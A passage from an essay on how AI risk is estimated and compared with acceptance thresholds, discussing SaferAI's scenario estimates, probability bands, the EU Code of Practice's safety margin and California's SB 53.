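The mean more than triples, although the only median that changes is the number of attempts, which doubles. The rest of the increase comes from greater uncertainty about the damage.

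In two of SaferAI's nine scenarios, by contrast, the mean risk estimate was lower with current AI than without it. These were espionage by the most capable attackers and ransomware attacks on large companies. Language models stood in for experts in eight of the nine scenarios. According to Murray and colleagues, the means fell because the language models predicted that AI tools would hinder the attackers, and because they gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the estimates without AI. A regulator who looked only at the means would credit AI with a reduction in risk that came partly from overconfident estimates.

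The estimate also depends on who makes it. Human experts and language models both assessed ransomware attacks on smaller businesses, and the experts' estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times the models' estimate. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers in decisions for now.

Even if the calculation were perfect, its users would need to choose the right bound. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues suggest that such a model could support, for example, the claim that if an AI system scores above some level on a test, we can be 90% confident that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year. This lower bound could justify restricting the system, but showing that the system meets a limit requires an upper bound. With AI, the invented distribution supports 90% confidence that expected damage is above $9 million and 90% confidence that it is below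 about $740 million.

These percentiles also leave out chance variation from year to year. This may matter little for common crimes, because many attacks average out. But a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster has an expected damage of $100 million a year, even though the actual damage is zero in almost every year. To find the probability that damage in a given year exceeds a limit, the analyst has to simulate this variation separately, which Murray and colleagues list as a possible extension. They also think their method probably underestimates risks with very long tails, and would model those separately.

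### Risk in bands of ten

Some analysts doubt that anyone can estimate AI risks this finely. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) ask assessors to place each risk in one band for likelihood and another for severity, each spanning orders of magnitude. They argue for bands because unprecedented events have no failure records from which to calculate a precise probability. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

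A regulator still has to choose a point in a probability band to compare it with a numerical limit. If an assessor puts a probability between 1% and 10% and spreads her credence evenly on a logarithmic scale, the median is 3.2%, the mean is 3.9% and the 95th percentile is 8.9%. The mean and median are close because the band cuts off both tails. Choosing between the lower and upper ends of the band matters much more than choosing between the mean and median. The framework's risk levels appear to be based on the lower end of each likelihood band, which in this example would understate the mean by a factor of four.

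The gap grows when the assessor multiplies bands. Suppose a disaster requires that a capability exists (10% to 100%), that someone misuses it (1% to 10%) and that the misuse causes the harm (1% to 10%). Multiplying the lower ends gives 1 in 100,000, and multiplying the upper ends gives 1 in 100. If the three are independent, the mean is about 6 in 10,000, which is 60 times the lower figure and about a seventeenth of the upper one. Bands are useful for sorting risks that are far apart, but a risk whose band contains the threshold needs a more precise estimate or an explicit rule.

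### The safety margin in the EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is the most detailed official text on accepting AI risks. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code concerns "systemic" risks from the most advanced models. In Commitment 4 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), signatories promise to specify acceptance criteria and determine "whether the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". They then decide on that basis whether to proceed with developing or releasing the model.

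Each company must describe and justify its criteria in its framework, including a set of risk tiers. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the tiers must be measurable, based on capabilities and defined in advance, but companies choose how much risk is acceptable. The AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, but the tiers can leave out probability.

The Code also requires a safety margin. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, the margin allows for uncertainty in the assessment, safeguards that work less well than expected, and unexpected changes in the sources of risk. The review finds that companies often leave it out. The Code does not specify the size of the margin, a statistic or a confidence level.

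Unlike an upper percentile, a fixed margin does not grow with the uncertainty. If a company keeps its median estimate at a tenth of the acceptable risk, it can be more than 99.9% confident that the risk is acceptable when the error factor is 3, but only 79% confident when the error factor is 100. The same tenfold margin could therefore be ample for one company and too small for another.

California's SB 53 also relies on companies' own documents, requiring large developers to publish a framework. Stelling and colleagues report that the law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes the law as requiring developers to specify measurable thresholds for catastrophic risk, but notes that there is no wide agreement on when a risk becomes intolerable. SB 53 also does not specify which estimate developers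 should compare with their thresholds.

This leaves a developer free to choose both the limit and the estimate. For example, the developer of the hypothetical system in the previous section could set a limit of 0.1% and meet it by reporting the median instead of the mean. A regulator could prevent this by requiring every framework to state which estimate it uses and, for an upper bound, the confidence level. Developers could still set their own limits, but outsiders could compare them.
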